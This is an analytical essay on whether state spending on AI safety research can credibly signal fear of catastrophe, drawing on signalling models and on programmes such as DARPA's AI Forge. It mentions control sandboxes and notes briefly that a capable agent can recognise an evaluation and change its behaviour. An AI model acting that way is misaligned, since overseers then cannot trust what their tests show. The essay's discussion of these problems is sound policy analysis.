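# Why AI safety spending may not distinguish a fearful state from an ambitious one

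## What a rival wants to learn from a safety budget

AI safety research aims to make advanced AI systems do what people intend and to detect when they don't. Governments now fund some of it. A government that fears an AI catastrophe, such as losing control of an advanced system, may cite this spending to convince other governments that its fear is real. Whether those governments should be convinced is a question for the theory of costly signals, which economists and political scientists developed to explain how people with a reason to lie can still be credible.

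The United States announced a programme of this kind on 1 June 2026. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) describes a joint effort by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research arm, and the National Science Foundation, with help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office for AI testing and standards. University teams will work on fifteen research challenges, using models and computing power from the companies that build the most capable systems. One challenge is to design sandboxes, sealed environments that contain an AI agent assumed to be untrustworthy. Another is to correct an agent mid-task when it strays from its operator's intent. The announcement gives no budget for the programme.

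Suppose that analysts in Beijing have to report on what this shows. They find a concern with keeping "meaningful human control" over future, more capable systems in the research guide that DARPA published for the programme, which is what a frightened government would write. A few pages earlier, they find the strategic aim that "American AI dominance" should rest on secure and reliable systems, as a government in a hurry to win would write.

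### Two kinds of state

A fearful state, as the term is used here, gives real weight to the risk of an AI catastrophe and would give up some advantage to avoid one. An ambitious state seeks advantage from AI and gives that risk little or no weight. A real government can both want the lead and fear a catastrophe, but the pure types make the analysts' problem easier to state.

The difference matters because a fearful state may be willing to slow down if its rival does, but an ambitious one will not. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on the race to build artificial superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), describes the racing states as being in a "trust dilemma". They would do better by holding back together, but each has to trust the other to do it. The paper argues for restraint because a superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage only if its capabilities grew extremely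 fast, which is also when its makers would be most likely to lose control of it.

A fearful state's choice depends on what it believes about its rival, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the state values mutual restraint at 3, racing alone at 2, a race between both at 1, and restraint while the rival races at 0. If it thinks the rival will hold back with probability *p*, restraint is worth 3*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Restraint is better only when *p* is above one half. An ambitious rival races in any case, so *p* can't exceed the probability that the rival is fearful. A fearful state that thinks its rival is probably ambitious will therefore race, even though it would much prefer mutual restraint. A fearful rival faces the same calculation, so for both to hold back, each has to believe that the other is afraid and, strictly, that the other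 believes this too.

*The Manhattan Trap* makes the strong assumption that states are rational and well informed. A government that has never studied the danger acts like an ambitious state, whatever it might want if it thought the danger through. The paper therefore treats mutual understanding of the dangers as something states still have to establish.

A rival would also like to verify that a state would not use powerful AI against it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could credibly promise not to "trample" its adversaries if AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead so large that its holder could impose its will without serious risk. A state could prove that it fears losing control of its own AI without easing its rivals' worry about being trampled. The paper finds that such a promise is hard to make credible to adversaries who are already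 very confident of the worst, but more workable with those who remain uncertain. Presumably, a safety budget can likewise inform only analysts who have not made up their minds about whether the state is afraid.

### Why words do not settle it

A government gives up nothing by saying it is afraid. If saying so persuaded a rival to slow down, an ambitious state would have good reason to say it too and keep racing. The rival's analysts know this, so they discount the statement even when the government means it.

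The diplomacy of autumn 2026 produced many such statements. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported in September that the two governments would begin talks by November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks should prevent misunderstandings and keep human judgment in control, and he warned against illusions about the two countries' differences (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). After the leaders met, Bessent told CNBC that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to keep humans involved in every military decision made with AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks contained the agreement. Trump said of the technology that "we have to be careful", but he has also said he opposes any global regulation that would stifle it. He may well mean both,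 but an analyst in Beijing cannot tell from his words.

### Proof by expense

Michael Spence gave the standard answer to this kind of problem in 1973, using the job market as an example. An employer cannot see which applicants are able, and any applicant can claim to be. But suppose that a degree takes an able student less time and effort than a less able one. The employer can then pay graduates enough extra to make a degree worthwhile for able students but not for the others.

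Suppose the premium is worth 100,000 over a career, and the degree costs an able student the equivalent of 60,000 and a less able one 140,000. The able student enrolls and gains 40,000, while the less able student stays away because enrolling would mean a loss of 40,000. An employer can then infer that someone with a diploma is able, even if the course taught nothing useful.

That last clause was one of Spence's assumptions. As Quek (2021) notes in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, education in the model does not make anyone more productive. This is the assumption that matters most for safety budgets. If the course also taught a skill worth 50,000 to whoever took it, the less able student would come out 10,000 ahead by enrolling. Everyone would then get a diploma, and the employer would learn nothing from it, even though it cost as much as before.

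A costly signal is an action that reveals something about the sender because a different kind of sender would find it too expensive. A large expense is therefore a signal only if the other kind of sender would decline to pay it, even after counting the benefits of the purchase.

### Four ways for a state to pay

James Fearon adapted the idea to relations between states, where the hidden fact was usually resolve, a government's willingness to fight. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), he distinguished two ways for leaders to make a threat believable. They can sink costs, by paying for something at once, or tie hands, by arranging to suffer later if they don't carry out the threat. Quek observed that these differ both in when the state pays and in whether its later conduct changes the amount. Those two properties allow four combinations, and Quek named the other two installment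 costs and reducible costs.

| Cost | When the state pays | Does its later conduct change the bill? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | When it sends the signal | No | Mobilising troops |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it backs down | A public threat that voters will punish a leader for dropping |
| Installment | Later | No | Maintaining a nuclear base in an ally's territory |
| Reducible | When it sends the signal | Yes, it recovers part of the cost if it follows through | Bomb shelters, which make a war less costly if one comes |

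Real actions rarely fit a single category. Mobilising troops is the stock example of a sunk cost, but it also improves the chance of winning, and Fearon thought there were few pure cases. The nuclear base also combines categories, since building it is a sunk cost and maintaining it is an installment cost. Quek puts the special infrastructure for storing nuclear weapons at existing airbases at 384 million dollars in total, and estimates that a single NATO base with twenty warheads costs about 260 million dollars a year to maintain.

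A research budget divides in much the same way. Money that a government has already spent on safety research is mostly a sunk cost, because it cannot recover the researchers' salaries whether it later shows restraint or races. Some of the money buys computers, though, which the government can put to other uses. Money that it has only promised is an installment cost. Quek draws this distinction for military bases, where an announcement commits a state to a future cost that becomes sunk only as the state builds.

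Some installments bind the sender completely, for instance when quitting would cost more than continuing. Others leave the sender free to stop paying, and Quek points out that these may need support from tied hands before anyone believes them. Research budgets are usually of this weaker kind, since a finance minister can cut next year's grants. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised an additional £120 million for the AI Security Institute, which tests powerful models before their release. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* noted that the annual budget was still four days away, so a foreign observer had seen a commitment but no spending. AI Forge was even less tangible when it was announced, because DARPA was still asking universities to describe what they could do and planned to launch the forum that would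 fund projects later in the summer. The analysts in Beijing could see that the cost would come in installments, but not how large they would be.

### What the money buys

The research falls into a few overlapping fields. Alignment is the attempt to make an AI system pursue the goals its developers or operators intend. It can fail because the training objective does not capture what people wanted, or because a system that behaves well in training goes wrong in situations that training did not cover.

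Control means keeping a system within set limits, even if it has unintended goals, by using sandboxes, monitoring and ways to interrupt it. DARPA uses the word more broadly, for any technique that makes a system reliably carry out human intent, so its guide puts much of what others call alignment under control. An analyst who compares two countries' spending on "control" could easily be comparing different things.

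Interpretability is the effort to find out why a model does what it does, from its internal workings or its behaviour. Robustness is a system's ability to keep working as intended under attack or in unfamiliar conditions; AI Forge concentrates on attack by "a thinking adversary". Researchers in all these fields also need evaluations, which test whether a model is capable of dangerous behaviour or inclined to it. Evaluations are hard to build because a capable agent can learn to recognise a test and change its behaviour in response.

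### From resolve to AI

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner brought costly signals into AI policy in October 2023 with *Decoding Intentions*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They worried that governments and companies competing to deploy more capable systems could misjudge each other's intentions. The report adopts all four kinds of cost and matches AI measures to each. A public commitment to test models ties hands, and large investments in testing facilities are sunk costs. Sustained verification of AI systems, or accounting for the use of AI chips in data centres, is an installment cost. The report lists investment in more interpretable models as a reducible cost.

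The report made it possible to discuss a laboratory or a testing programme in the terms used for mobilisations and military bases, but it helps little with the present problem. Its three case studies cover military AI, the promotion of democratic values in AI, and how companies release language models. None is about a state trying to prove that it fears catastrophe. The report also briefly defines a costly signal as one where the sender loses something if it backs down. That definition suits tied hands better than sunk costs, which the sender incurs whether or not it keeps its word.

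The entry on interpretability matters because AI Forge will fund interpretability research, among other things. In Quek's scheme, a state recovers a reducible cost by doing what it said it would do. Shelters, for example, are useful to a state that goes to war but nearly worthless to one that was bluffing, so building them makes a threat more credible. Interpretability research fits this description reasonably well when the state has promised to field dependable AI, because it recovers the money by keeping that promise. But the research is poor evidence that a state fears catastrophe, because a government without that fear can also use a model its operators understand, and it gets the same return while it races.

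Fearon's definition of a sunk cost raises the same difficulty. In the pure case, the spending leaves fighting and backing down exactly as attractive to the sender as before, much as Spence's degree leaves the student no more productive. But those who fund safety research hope it will be useful. Besides confirming how much Washington has spent, analysts in Beijing therefore need to know whether a state unconcerned about catastrophe would have refused to pay for the same research.

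## When a cost separates two kinds of state

An ambitious state will not fund safety research if the cost exceeds the total benefit. The research itself is useful, and a rival may slow down if the spending convinces it that the state is fearful. A fearful state gets the same two benefits in different amounts, so whether its spending can show that it is fearful depends on how its benefits compare with an ambitious state's.

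### A model with four quantities

A simple model shows how they combine. It is only an illustration, and it uses invented numbers, in billions of dollars.

Each state has a baseline budget, which is what it would spend on safety research if no rival were watching. This is *a* for the ambitious state and *f* for the fearful one. Spending up to the baseline pays for itself, while anything above it returns nothing apart from any effect on the rival's opinion. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) divides military spending in much the same way. States prepare for war until another step would cost more than it gains them, and they may then go further in order to communicate.

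Each state also gains something when its rival concludes that it is fearful. This value of being believed is *B_A* for the ambitious state and *B_F* for the fearful one.

If the ambitious state raises its budget from *a* to *x* and its rival takes it for a fearful state, the ambitious state wastes *x* − *a* and gains *B_A*. The deception is worthwhile as long as the waste is no bigger than the gain, so an ambitious state will imitate any budget up to *a* + *B_A*. By the same reasoning, a fearful state will spend up to *f* + *B_F* to avoid being mistaken for an ambitious one. A budget therefore separates the two if it is above *a* + *B_A* and no higher than *f* + *B_F*.

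Suppose safety research is worth nothing to the ambitious state (*a* = 0) and 5 to the fearful state (*f* = 5), and each gains 6 from being believed to be fearful. The ambitious state will imitate budgets up to 6, and the fearful state will pay up to 11, so a budget above 6 and up to 11 proves that a state is fearful.

Suppose that dependable AI is worth 7 of spending to any state, whether or not it fears catastrophe. Both baselines rise by 7, to 7 and 12. The ambitious state will now spend up to 13, so only budgets above 13 and up to 18 separate the two states. A budget of 10 would previously have identified a state as fearful, but it is now less than a fearful state would spend if nobody were watching.

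Finally, if those baselines stay the same but the ambitious state gains 12 from being believed, it will spend up to 19. The fearful state will still spend at most 18, so no budget separates them.

| | *a* | *f* | *B_A* | *B_F* | Ambitious state pays up to | Fearful state pays up to | Budgets that prove fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research useful only against catastrophe | 0 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 11 | Above 6, up to 11 |
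| Research also worth 7 to any state | 7 | 12 | 6 | 6 | 13 | 18 | Above 13, up to 18 |
| Ambitious state gains more from belief | 7 | 12 | 12 | 6 | 19 | 18 | None |

### What usefulness does to the price

When dependable AI is useful to both states, the fearful state has to spend more to distinguish itself, but its sacrifice does not grow. In the first row of the table, it has to spend slightly more than 6, about 1 above its baseline of 5. In the second row, dependable AI is worth 7 to both states, which raises the fearful state's baseline to 12 and the spending it needs to slightly more than 13, so the difference is still about 1.

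A fearful state has no reason to pay more than this minimum. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026) proves the corresponding result for a different signalling game. The sender with something good to reveal chooses the cheapest signal that the other kind of sender won't copy, and is better off for sending it. The other kind sends nothing, since it would gain nothing by paying to be recognised. Outcomes with more expensive signals fail a standard test that rules out unreasonable beliefs about senders who depart from the expected behaviour.

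Common usefulness alone doesn't prevent a fearful state from proving itself, but it misleads an observer who judges by total spending. It also matters a great deal when a state's spending is limited. Suppose a country has only enough qualified researchers and suitable computers to absorb 12 of spending. In the first row of the table, a fearful state can still prove itself, because a budget of 7 is enough. In the second row it can't, because an ambitious state would imitate every budget the country could absorb. Capacity plays a similar part in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, where both kinds of sender can settle on the same signal only if it uses up the capacity for the kind that is harder to substitute.

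The fearful state can prove its fear only if *f* + *B_F* is greater than *a* + *B_A*, or equivalently, if *f* − *a* is greater than *B_A* − *B_F*. The extra value it places on the research must exceed the extra value the ambitious state places on being believed. If *f* alone exceeds *a* + *B_A*, the fearful state's ordinary budget already proves its fear, so it doesn't need to spend more.

In practice, the rival would have to guess the ambitious state's baseline, *a*, which the analysis here treats as known. If *B_A* is 6, an analyst in Beijing who puts *a* at 2 will find a budget of 10 convincing, but a colleague who puts *a* at 7 will not. Washington would have to spend more than 13 to persuade them both, so the budget it needs depends on the more sceptical analyst's estimate. That analyst has good reason to put *a* well above zero, because armies and companies also want AI that works.

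The baseline is hard to estimate even in familiar military cases. Sawada and colleagues cite NATO's 2018 Trident Juncture exercise. Jens Stoltenberg, then the alliance's secretary general, said it would strengthen the allies' ability to operate together and send a clear message. If NATO would have held the same exercise for the training alone, it was poor evidence of resolve. To judge that, an outsider would have had to know how large an exercise the training required.

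In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest raise the same difficulty about AI research. They consider research on making models follow a specification, a document that sets out how a developer wants its model to behave. The money and the researchers' time could both count as costly signals, but they warn that the signal's value may depend on how much governments and developers would have invested by default. Since both want models that follow instructions, Patell and Guest think observers may learn little from the spending unless the government has also publicly promised restraint. Such a promise makes clear what the spending is meant to signal, but it doesn't change how much an ambitious state would have spent anyway.

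Quek's experiments offer some support for the idea of a threshold. People found signals with low sunk costs no more credible than costless ones, but found signals with high sunk costs much more credible. Installment costs produced the same pattern. Only reducible costs, which the sender can partly recover by keeping its word, improved credibility even when they were low. Because these experiments measured perceptions, they can't establish where the threshold lies for a real state, or whether observers would place it correctly.

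### Who gains more from being believed

A cost can separate two kinds of state either because it is higher for one kind or because one kind gains more from being believed. In Spence's model, able and less able students gained equally from a diploma, but it cost the less able ones more. In crises between states, the difference is usually in the gain. A state that cares more about a disputed territory gains more when its opponent believes it will fight, so it will spend more to be believed even if mobilising costs both kinds of state the same.

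For safety budgets, the difference in cost should help the fearful state, which wants more of the research for its own sake, but the difference in gain may well hurt it. In the earlier example of the race, a fearful state valued mutual restraint at 3 and a race between both at 1. If it persuades a fearful rival to hold back, it holds back too and gains 2. An ambitious state that deceives the same rival into holding back will race alone. If it values racing alone at 5 and a race between both at 1, it gains 4. Being believed is then worth twice as much to the ambitious state as to the fearful one, and in the last row of the table, that ratio left no budget that could separate them.

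Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, argues that states can reassure each other with costly signals if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. This condition is plausible for a gesture that leaves the sender exposed, such as a unilateral withdrawal of troops. A state that would never cooperate has little reason to run that risk, unless it expects to gain from the trust it wins. But a research budget leaves the sender much less exposed, because if the rival keeps racing, the sender has spent some money and still has the research.

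*Signaling under the Security Dilemma* describes the optimistic view that well-meaning states should always be able to find a signal that is costly enough to be credible but not too costly to risk. In the model, this means that *f* + *B_F* always exceeds *a* + *B_A*. The paper also reports laboratory tests of Kydd's theory, which strongly supported the direction of the effects he predicted. People apparently do respond to costly reassurance, but the tests don't establish that a separating signal exists in every case, and the last row of the table is a case without one.

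### A game that no sunk cost can solve

*Demonstrating Restraint* also contains a formal game in which the signal fails completely because the deceiver has more to gain. Patell and Guest adapt the game from Fearon's work on threats but reverse the message, so that a state wants its opponent to believe it would not use an advantage.

There are two players. State A is going to acquire a decisive strategic advantage through AI, and State B knows this. A is either restrained or aggressive, and only A knows which. B begins with some probability, π, that A is restrained. The game then has three stages:

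1. A chooses how much to spend on a signal, *m*, which may be zero.
2. B observes *m* and decides whether to start a preventive war. If it does, the game ends.
3. If there has been no war, A acquires its advantage and decides whether to exploit it at B's expense.

War costs each side *c*. An aggressive A gains *V_D* from exploiting its advantage, while a restrained A gains nothing from it. B loses *V_B* if A exploits the advantage. Since *V_B* is larger than *c*, B would rather fight than let that happen. The signal is a sunk cost, so A pays *m* in every case.

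| Outcome | State A's payoff | State B's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| B starts a preventive war | −*c* − *m* | −*c* |
| A exploits its advantage | *V_D* − *m* if aggressive, −*m* if restrained | −*V_B* |
| A holds back | −*m* | 0 |

Suppose the signal separates the two types. The restrained state pays *m* and B leaves it alone, while the aggressive state pays nothing and B attacks it. This arrangement lasts only if neither type would rather switch to the other's choice.

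The restrained state's payoff is −*m* if it spends the money. If it didn't, B would attack and the restrained state's payoff would be −*c*. It therefore spends the money only if *m* is no more than *c*, the cost of the war it avoids.

The aggressive state gets −*c* if it does not signal. If it paid *m* to signal, B would take it for a restrained state and leave it alone, and it would then exploit its advantage for a payoff of *V_D* − *m*. To remove the incentive to imitate, *V_D* − *m* must be no greater than −*c*, so *m* must be at least *V_D* + *c*. But the restrained state will pay no more than *c*. Because *V_D* is positive, no signal satisfies both requirements.

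Suppose, for illustration, that avoiding a war is worth 4 (*c*) to each state and that dominating its rival is worth another 5 (*V_D*) to the aggressive state. Paying gets the restrained state only the first benefit, so it stops paying when the price reaches 4. The aggressive state gets both benefits, so it stops at 9. Any price high enough to deter the aggressive state therefore also deters the restrained one.

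Patell and Guest also consider an aggressive state that would suffer if it left its advantage unused, perhaps because its rival might then catch up. This penalty does not help the signal separate the two kinds of state, because an aggressive state that has paid a sunk cost still prefers to exploit its advantage and so never suffers the penalty.

Installment costs also fail to separate the two states. A state that promises ten years of funding pays *m* later, and in the model it pays nothing if war comes first. That changes A's payoff from −*c* − *m* to −*c* when B attacks a state that has promised to pay. But in the proposed arrangement B attacks only a state that has promised nothing, so the restrained state would still pay at most *c* and the aggressive one at most *V_D* + *c*. The result would change only if the cost depended on how A used its advantage, for example if A placed assets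 in escrow and forfeited them for attacking.

If both types send the same signal, B learns nothing from it and acts on the belief it started with. B loses an average of (1 − π)*V_B* by leaving A alone and *c* by fighting. If *c* is 4 and *V_B* is 20, B attacks when it thinks A is more than 20% likely to be aggressive. If B's initial estimate was below 20%, it holds back, but not because of the signal, though a government in A's position could easily conclude that its spending had worked.

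### From restraint to fear

The restrained and aggressive types would use dominance differently, but they are equally afraid of losing control of their own AI, and neither has any use for what *m* buys. States do want some safety research for themselves, however, and a fearful state presumably wants more of it than an ambitious one.

To apply the result to fear, suppose that the fearful state is also restrained and the ambitious state is also aggressive. Being believed is worth *c* to the fearful state and *V_D* + *c* to the ambitious one. With the baselines added, the fearful state will spend up to *f* + *c* and the ambitious state up to *a* + *V_D* + *c*. The cost of war is the same for both and cancels out, so separation returns, but only if *f* − *a* exceeds *V_D*.

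If *c* is still 4, *V_D* is still 5, and the baselines are still 7 for the ambitious state and 12 for the fearful one, both states will spend up to 16, so no budget separates them. If the fearful state's baseline were 13, it would spend up to 17, and a budget of 17 would prove that it is fearful. The original impossibility result is the special case in which both states want the same amount of research for their own purposes.

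In reality, *V_D* could be enormous compared with any research budget. Patell and Guest point out that powerful AI might produce so much economic growth that a sum that is very large today would be trivial to the state that had it. But their game treats the advantage as certain. If A has only a small chance of getting it, the expected gain from deception shrinks in proportion. If dominance would be worth 2,000 billion dollars and the chance of achieving it is 1%, the expected gain is 20 billion. As long as B still considered the danger worth a war, a fearful state would have to want over 20 billion dollars more safety research than an ambitious one before B could tell them apart by their budgets.

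The assumption that fear and restraint go together may also be wrong. A fearful government that still meant to dominate its rivals would gain as much as an ambitious one from being left alone, so it could afford to spend as much to be believed. But proof of its fear would give B no reason to leave it alone.

Sawada and colleagues describe an exception to the rule that a signal has to be expensive. In their model, before a state learns how resolved it will be, it commits to a different visible action for each level of resolve. Because the state cannot change these assignments later, the actions only have to be distinguishable, and a very small expense is enough. The usual meaning can even be reversed, so that the less resolved state spends the money. Sawada and colleagues suggest laws or automated systems as ways to make the commitment, and they see a partial precedent in the American DEFCON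 scale, which ties prearranged military measures to levels of threat.

A legislature could try something similar for AI by tying next year's safety budget to a future assessment of catastrophic risk. This would suit a government that has not studied the danger and doesn't know how worried it will become, but would do little for one that already knows it is unafraid and can write the rule accordingly. The rival would also have to trust that the government couldn't influence the assessment.

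### When the signal strengthens the bluffer

The model has so far treated money above the baseline as pure waste, but research rarely stops being useful so abruptly. An extra project on robustness might still prevent some failures in deployed systems, even if the benefit didn't justify the cost.

Suppose each dollar above the baseline returns 50 cents' worth of benefit to either state. The net cost of extra spending is then halved, so a state will go twice as far above its baseline to be believed, which doubles the effect of any difference in what the two states gain from belief. Suppose also that the ambitious state has a baseline of 7 and gains *B_A* = 9 from being believed, while the fearful state has a baseline of 12 and gains *B_F* = 6. If extra money returns nothing, the ambitious state stops at 16 and the fearful one at 18, so a budget of 17 separates them. If half of it comes back,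 the ambitious state goes up to 25 and the fearful one only to 24. The fearful state can then no longer prove its motive by spending, although neither state wants the research more than before or gains more from being believed.

Military mobilisation poses a closely related problem, because it also makes the state that pays for it more likely to win. In Fearon's pure cases, where a signal only sinks costs or only ties hands, a state unwilling to fight does not bluff. According to Slantchev (2005), Fearon conjectured that the same would hold for sunk costs with military effects. Slantchev's model in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* shows that a state unwilling to fight may bluff when sunk costs have those effects.

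In the model, one state holds a territory and another may challenge for it. The holder doesn't know how much the challenger values the territory, but thinks every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. The holder first decides how many forces to mobilise. The challenger can then give up or mobilise. If the challenger mobilises, the holder can concede or resist. If the holder resists, the challenger must attack or back down.

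In one of Slantchev's numerical examples, the challenger would suffer heavy losses in a fight. The holder mobilises at a level of only 0.07, and the challenger must mobilise at 0.33 to make it concede. Challengers who value the territory at less than 0.33 stay out, because even a successful challenge would cost more than the territory is worth to them. All the others mobilise, but those who value it at between 0.33 and 0.42 are bluffing and would back down if the holder resisted.

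These bluffers make up 9% of all possible challengers and 13% of those who mobilise. The holder knows this but still concedes, because the other 87% are genuine and the mobilisation has made fighting them a worse prospect than before. The holder could have discouraged every bluffer by mobilising at about 0.28, but the extra forces would have cost more than they were worth. When Slantchev instead assumes that the challenger loses little by fighting, the holder arms more heavily and the bluffing disappears, but this brings a 19% chance of war.

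In a 2004 draft of the paper, Slantchev explained that the result depends on mobilisation being costly and raising the chance of victory. It also means that nobody calls the bluffs. A holder can test a verbal threat without making the opponent stronger, but a challenger that has mobilised is more dangerous to resist even if it probably won't fight.

Safety research resembles mobilisation to the extent that it gives an unafraid state more capable or more usable AI. The resemblance is incomplete because a state mobilises to look dangerous but spends on safety to look careful. In both cases, though, a state that is bluffing keeps what it paid for. If a rival slows down in response to an ambitious state's safety budget and later discovers its mistake, it may face an opponent with better systems as well as a longer lead.

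A state choosing how to signal may prefer a signal that is also useful in itself. The dissertation *Signaling or Safeguarding* finds that investing in readiness can be a better choice than a signal that ties the state's hands, because it also insures the state in case deterrence fails. This insurance is worth more to a state that dislikes risk and doubts that deterrence will work. A fearful government could sensibly fund safety research for the same reason, since the research would protect it even if its rival drew no conclusion from the spending. But an ambitious government could also value the research, as insurance against ordinary failures of its systems.

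### Evidence short of proof

Slantchev's mobilisation was informative despite the bluffers, because it removed the third of possible challengers who cared least and so raised the share of genuine ones from 58% to 87%. Safety budgets could be informative in the same partial way. In practice, ambitious states will differ in how much research they want and how much they expect to gain from deception, so a given budget may deter some of them but not others.

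The effect of spending on a rival's belief depends on what share of each kind of state would spend the money. Suppose analysts in Beijing initially think there is a 30% chance that Washington is fearful. They also think that 90% of fearful states and 70% of ambitious ones would fund a programme like the one they have observed. Out of 100 imaginary governments, 27 of the 30 fearful ones and 49 of the 70 ambitious ones would spend. Fearful governments make up 27 of those 76 spenders, so the analysts' estimate rises from 30% to about 36%.

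If only 10% of ambitious states would pay, just 7 ambitious governments join the 27 fearful ones, and the belief rises to about 79%. The fearful states are the same in both cases. The belief rises because the ratio between the two rates of spending changes from 9:7 to 9:1.

The difference could decide whether a rival slows down. In the earlier race example, a fearful state held back only if it thought its rival was more than 50% likely to be fearful too. A fearful Beijing would therefore keep racing if it put the chance that Washington was fearful at 36%, but at 79% it might stop if it also expected a fearful Washington to trust it in return.

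Declining to fund a safety programme can be more informative than funding it. If 90% of fearful states and 70% of ambitious states would fund the programme, then 3 of the 30 fearful governments and 21 of the 70 ambitious ones would decline. An analyst who saw Washington decline would lower the estimated probability that it is fearful from 30% to 12.5%, whereas funding would have raised it by only about six points. Under these assumptions, a fearful government has good reason to fund safety research even though doing so will persuade almost nobody that it is afraid.

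## What safety research gives an ambitious state

An ambitious state's baseline budget, *a*, depends on what safety research does for the state besides preventing a catastrophe. The research may make AI easier to sell, leave unsupervised, improve or command. The evidence for these benefits ranges from controlled experiments to a single speculative sentence.

### Models that follow instructions

A newly trained language model predicts how a text will continue, which is different from doing what a user asks. Given a question, it may answer or add more questions, because web pages contain both. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports the results of an attempt by OpenAI's alignment team to close this gap.

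The team hired 40 contractors, who first wrote examples of good answers. It trained GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, to imitate these examples. The contractors then ranked several answers to the same prompt, and the team trained a separate "reward model" to predict their rankings. Finally, the team used the reward model to score GPT-3's answers and adjusted GPT-3 to produce answers that scored higher. This method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, used about 13,000 prompts for the examples, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for the last stage.

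The contractors preferred the new model, InstructGPT, to the original GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks where the model should have used only information in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

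A government with no fear of catastrophe would want all of this. The test prompts came from OpenAI's customers, so the contractors were in effect choosing the better product. A model less than a hundredth of the size should also be much cheaper to run. Safety improved less consistently. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic answers when prompted to be respectful, but it did not improve significantly on two tests of bias.

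Developers have since made training on human feedback a standard step in building chat models. That confirms the method's value, but it also means the easiest gains have probably been made. A state setting next year's budget needs to know what additional spending will achieve, and an experiment from 2022 can't show that.

### What safety training costs

The training also made InstructGPT score lower than GPT-3 on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues called this an "alignment tax", a loss of ability that comes with better behaviour. They greatly reduced it by mixing in some of the kind of training the model had first received, and the contractors liked the answers just as much.

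*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax as a model's score on a set of general tests before safety training, minus its score afterwards. A model that drops from 80 to 77 has a tax of 3, and one that rises from 80 to 82 has a tax of −2. *SAVeR²* (2026), a paper on reasoning, counts only losses, so a model that improves has a tax of zero.

Under either definition, the answer depends on the choice of tests. InstructGPT lost performance on the public ones but did far better on prompts customers had written. A company would care more about the customers' prompts, and presumably so would a ministry that wanted to use the model.

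Recent research has focused on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Training them to refuse dangerous requests can disrupt that reasoning. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which Huang and colleagues trained such a model on two safety datasets. Greater safety came with a greater loss of general ability. The survey defines the tax as a loss that safety training will "inevitably" cause, and notes that known remedies still leave a slight loss.

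That definition assumes too much. Another survey, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), notes that studies of the tax measure different things under different conditions, and recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming a loss. Several recent experiments support this caution. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), a model generates its own examples for safety training. A small model trained this way was safer than one trained with a common reinforcement-learning method, and it reasoned about as well. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds synthetic text to a model's initial training and reports only a marginal effect on general ability. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists other remedies, such as using shorter chains of reasoning in the safety examples or freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning.

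None of these results shows that safety training makes a model reason better, but they suggest that developers can bring the loss of reasoning ability close to zero. The loss varies so much with the method that it is hard to call inevitable. Training a model to reason can also weaken its earlier safety training, so a state that pushes for ability may have to fund safety training twice if it wants a safe model.

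*Alignment Pretraining* notes that developers are more likely to adopt a safety technique if it is simple to implement and barely reduces a model's abilities. An ambitious state will adopt such a technique too. As researchers get better at limiting the loss of ability, a state's use of their methods reveals less about its fears.

### Safety scores that track ability

A foreign analyst has little chance of separating spending on safety from spending on ability in a budget if the two are hard to tell apart in the laboratory. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined how far common safety benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models, measure anything other than general ability. The title refers to presenting improvements in ability as progress in safety.

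The researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. From these they calculated one capability score per model, using the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. This score captured about 71% of the variation in the results. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the capability ranking and each safety ranking. A correlation of 100% would mean the rankings were identical, and zero would mean they were unrelated. A negative correlation would mean more capable models tended to be less safe.

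Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40% as low. For comparison, they cited a correlation of 81.5% between math scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams that test similar material. Their capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5%.

Two popular tests of alignment had correlations with capability in the same range. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, in which a language model grades answers to 80 conversational questions, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous models. Scores on both tests also correlated with the computing power developers used in training, at 79.8% and 61.5% respectively. A laboratory could therefore improve its alignment scores just by building a bigger model.

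This doesn't hold for all safety research. Ren and colleagues cite earlier methods that made models markedly more robust without necessarily making them more capable. They also found it hard to predict which benchmarks would be uncorrelated with capability, and concluded that researchers should measure the correlation instead of arguing about it. A low correlation shows only that a benchmark measures something other than capability, not that the benchmark is good.

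The correlations show that more capable models get better alignment scores, but they don't show that alignment research makes models more capable. InstructGPT is better evidence for that. The figures also come from chat models of the Llama 3 generation and may not hold for the agents that developers build now. They do show that a state could spend nothing on safety, train larger models and still report progress on well-known alignment tests.

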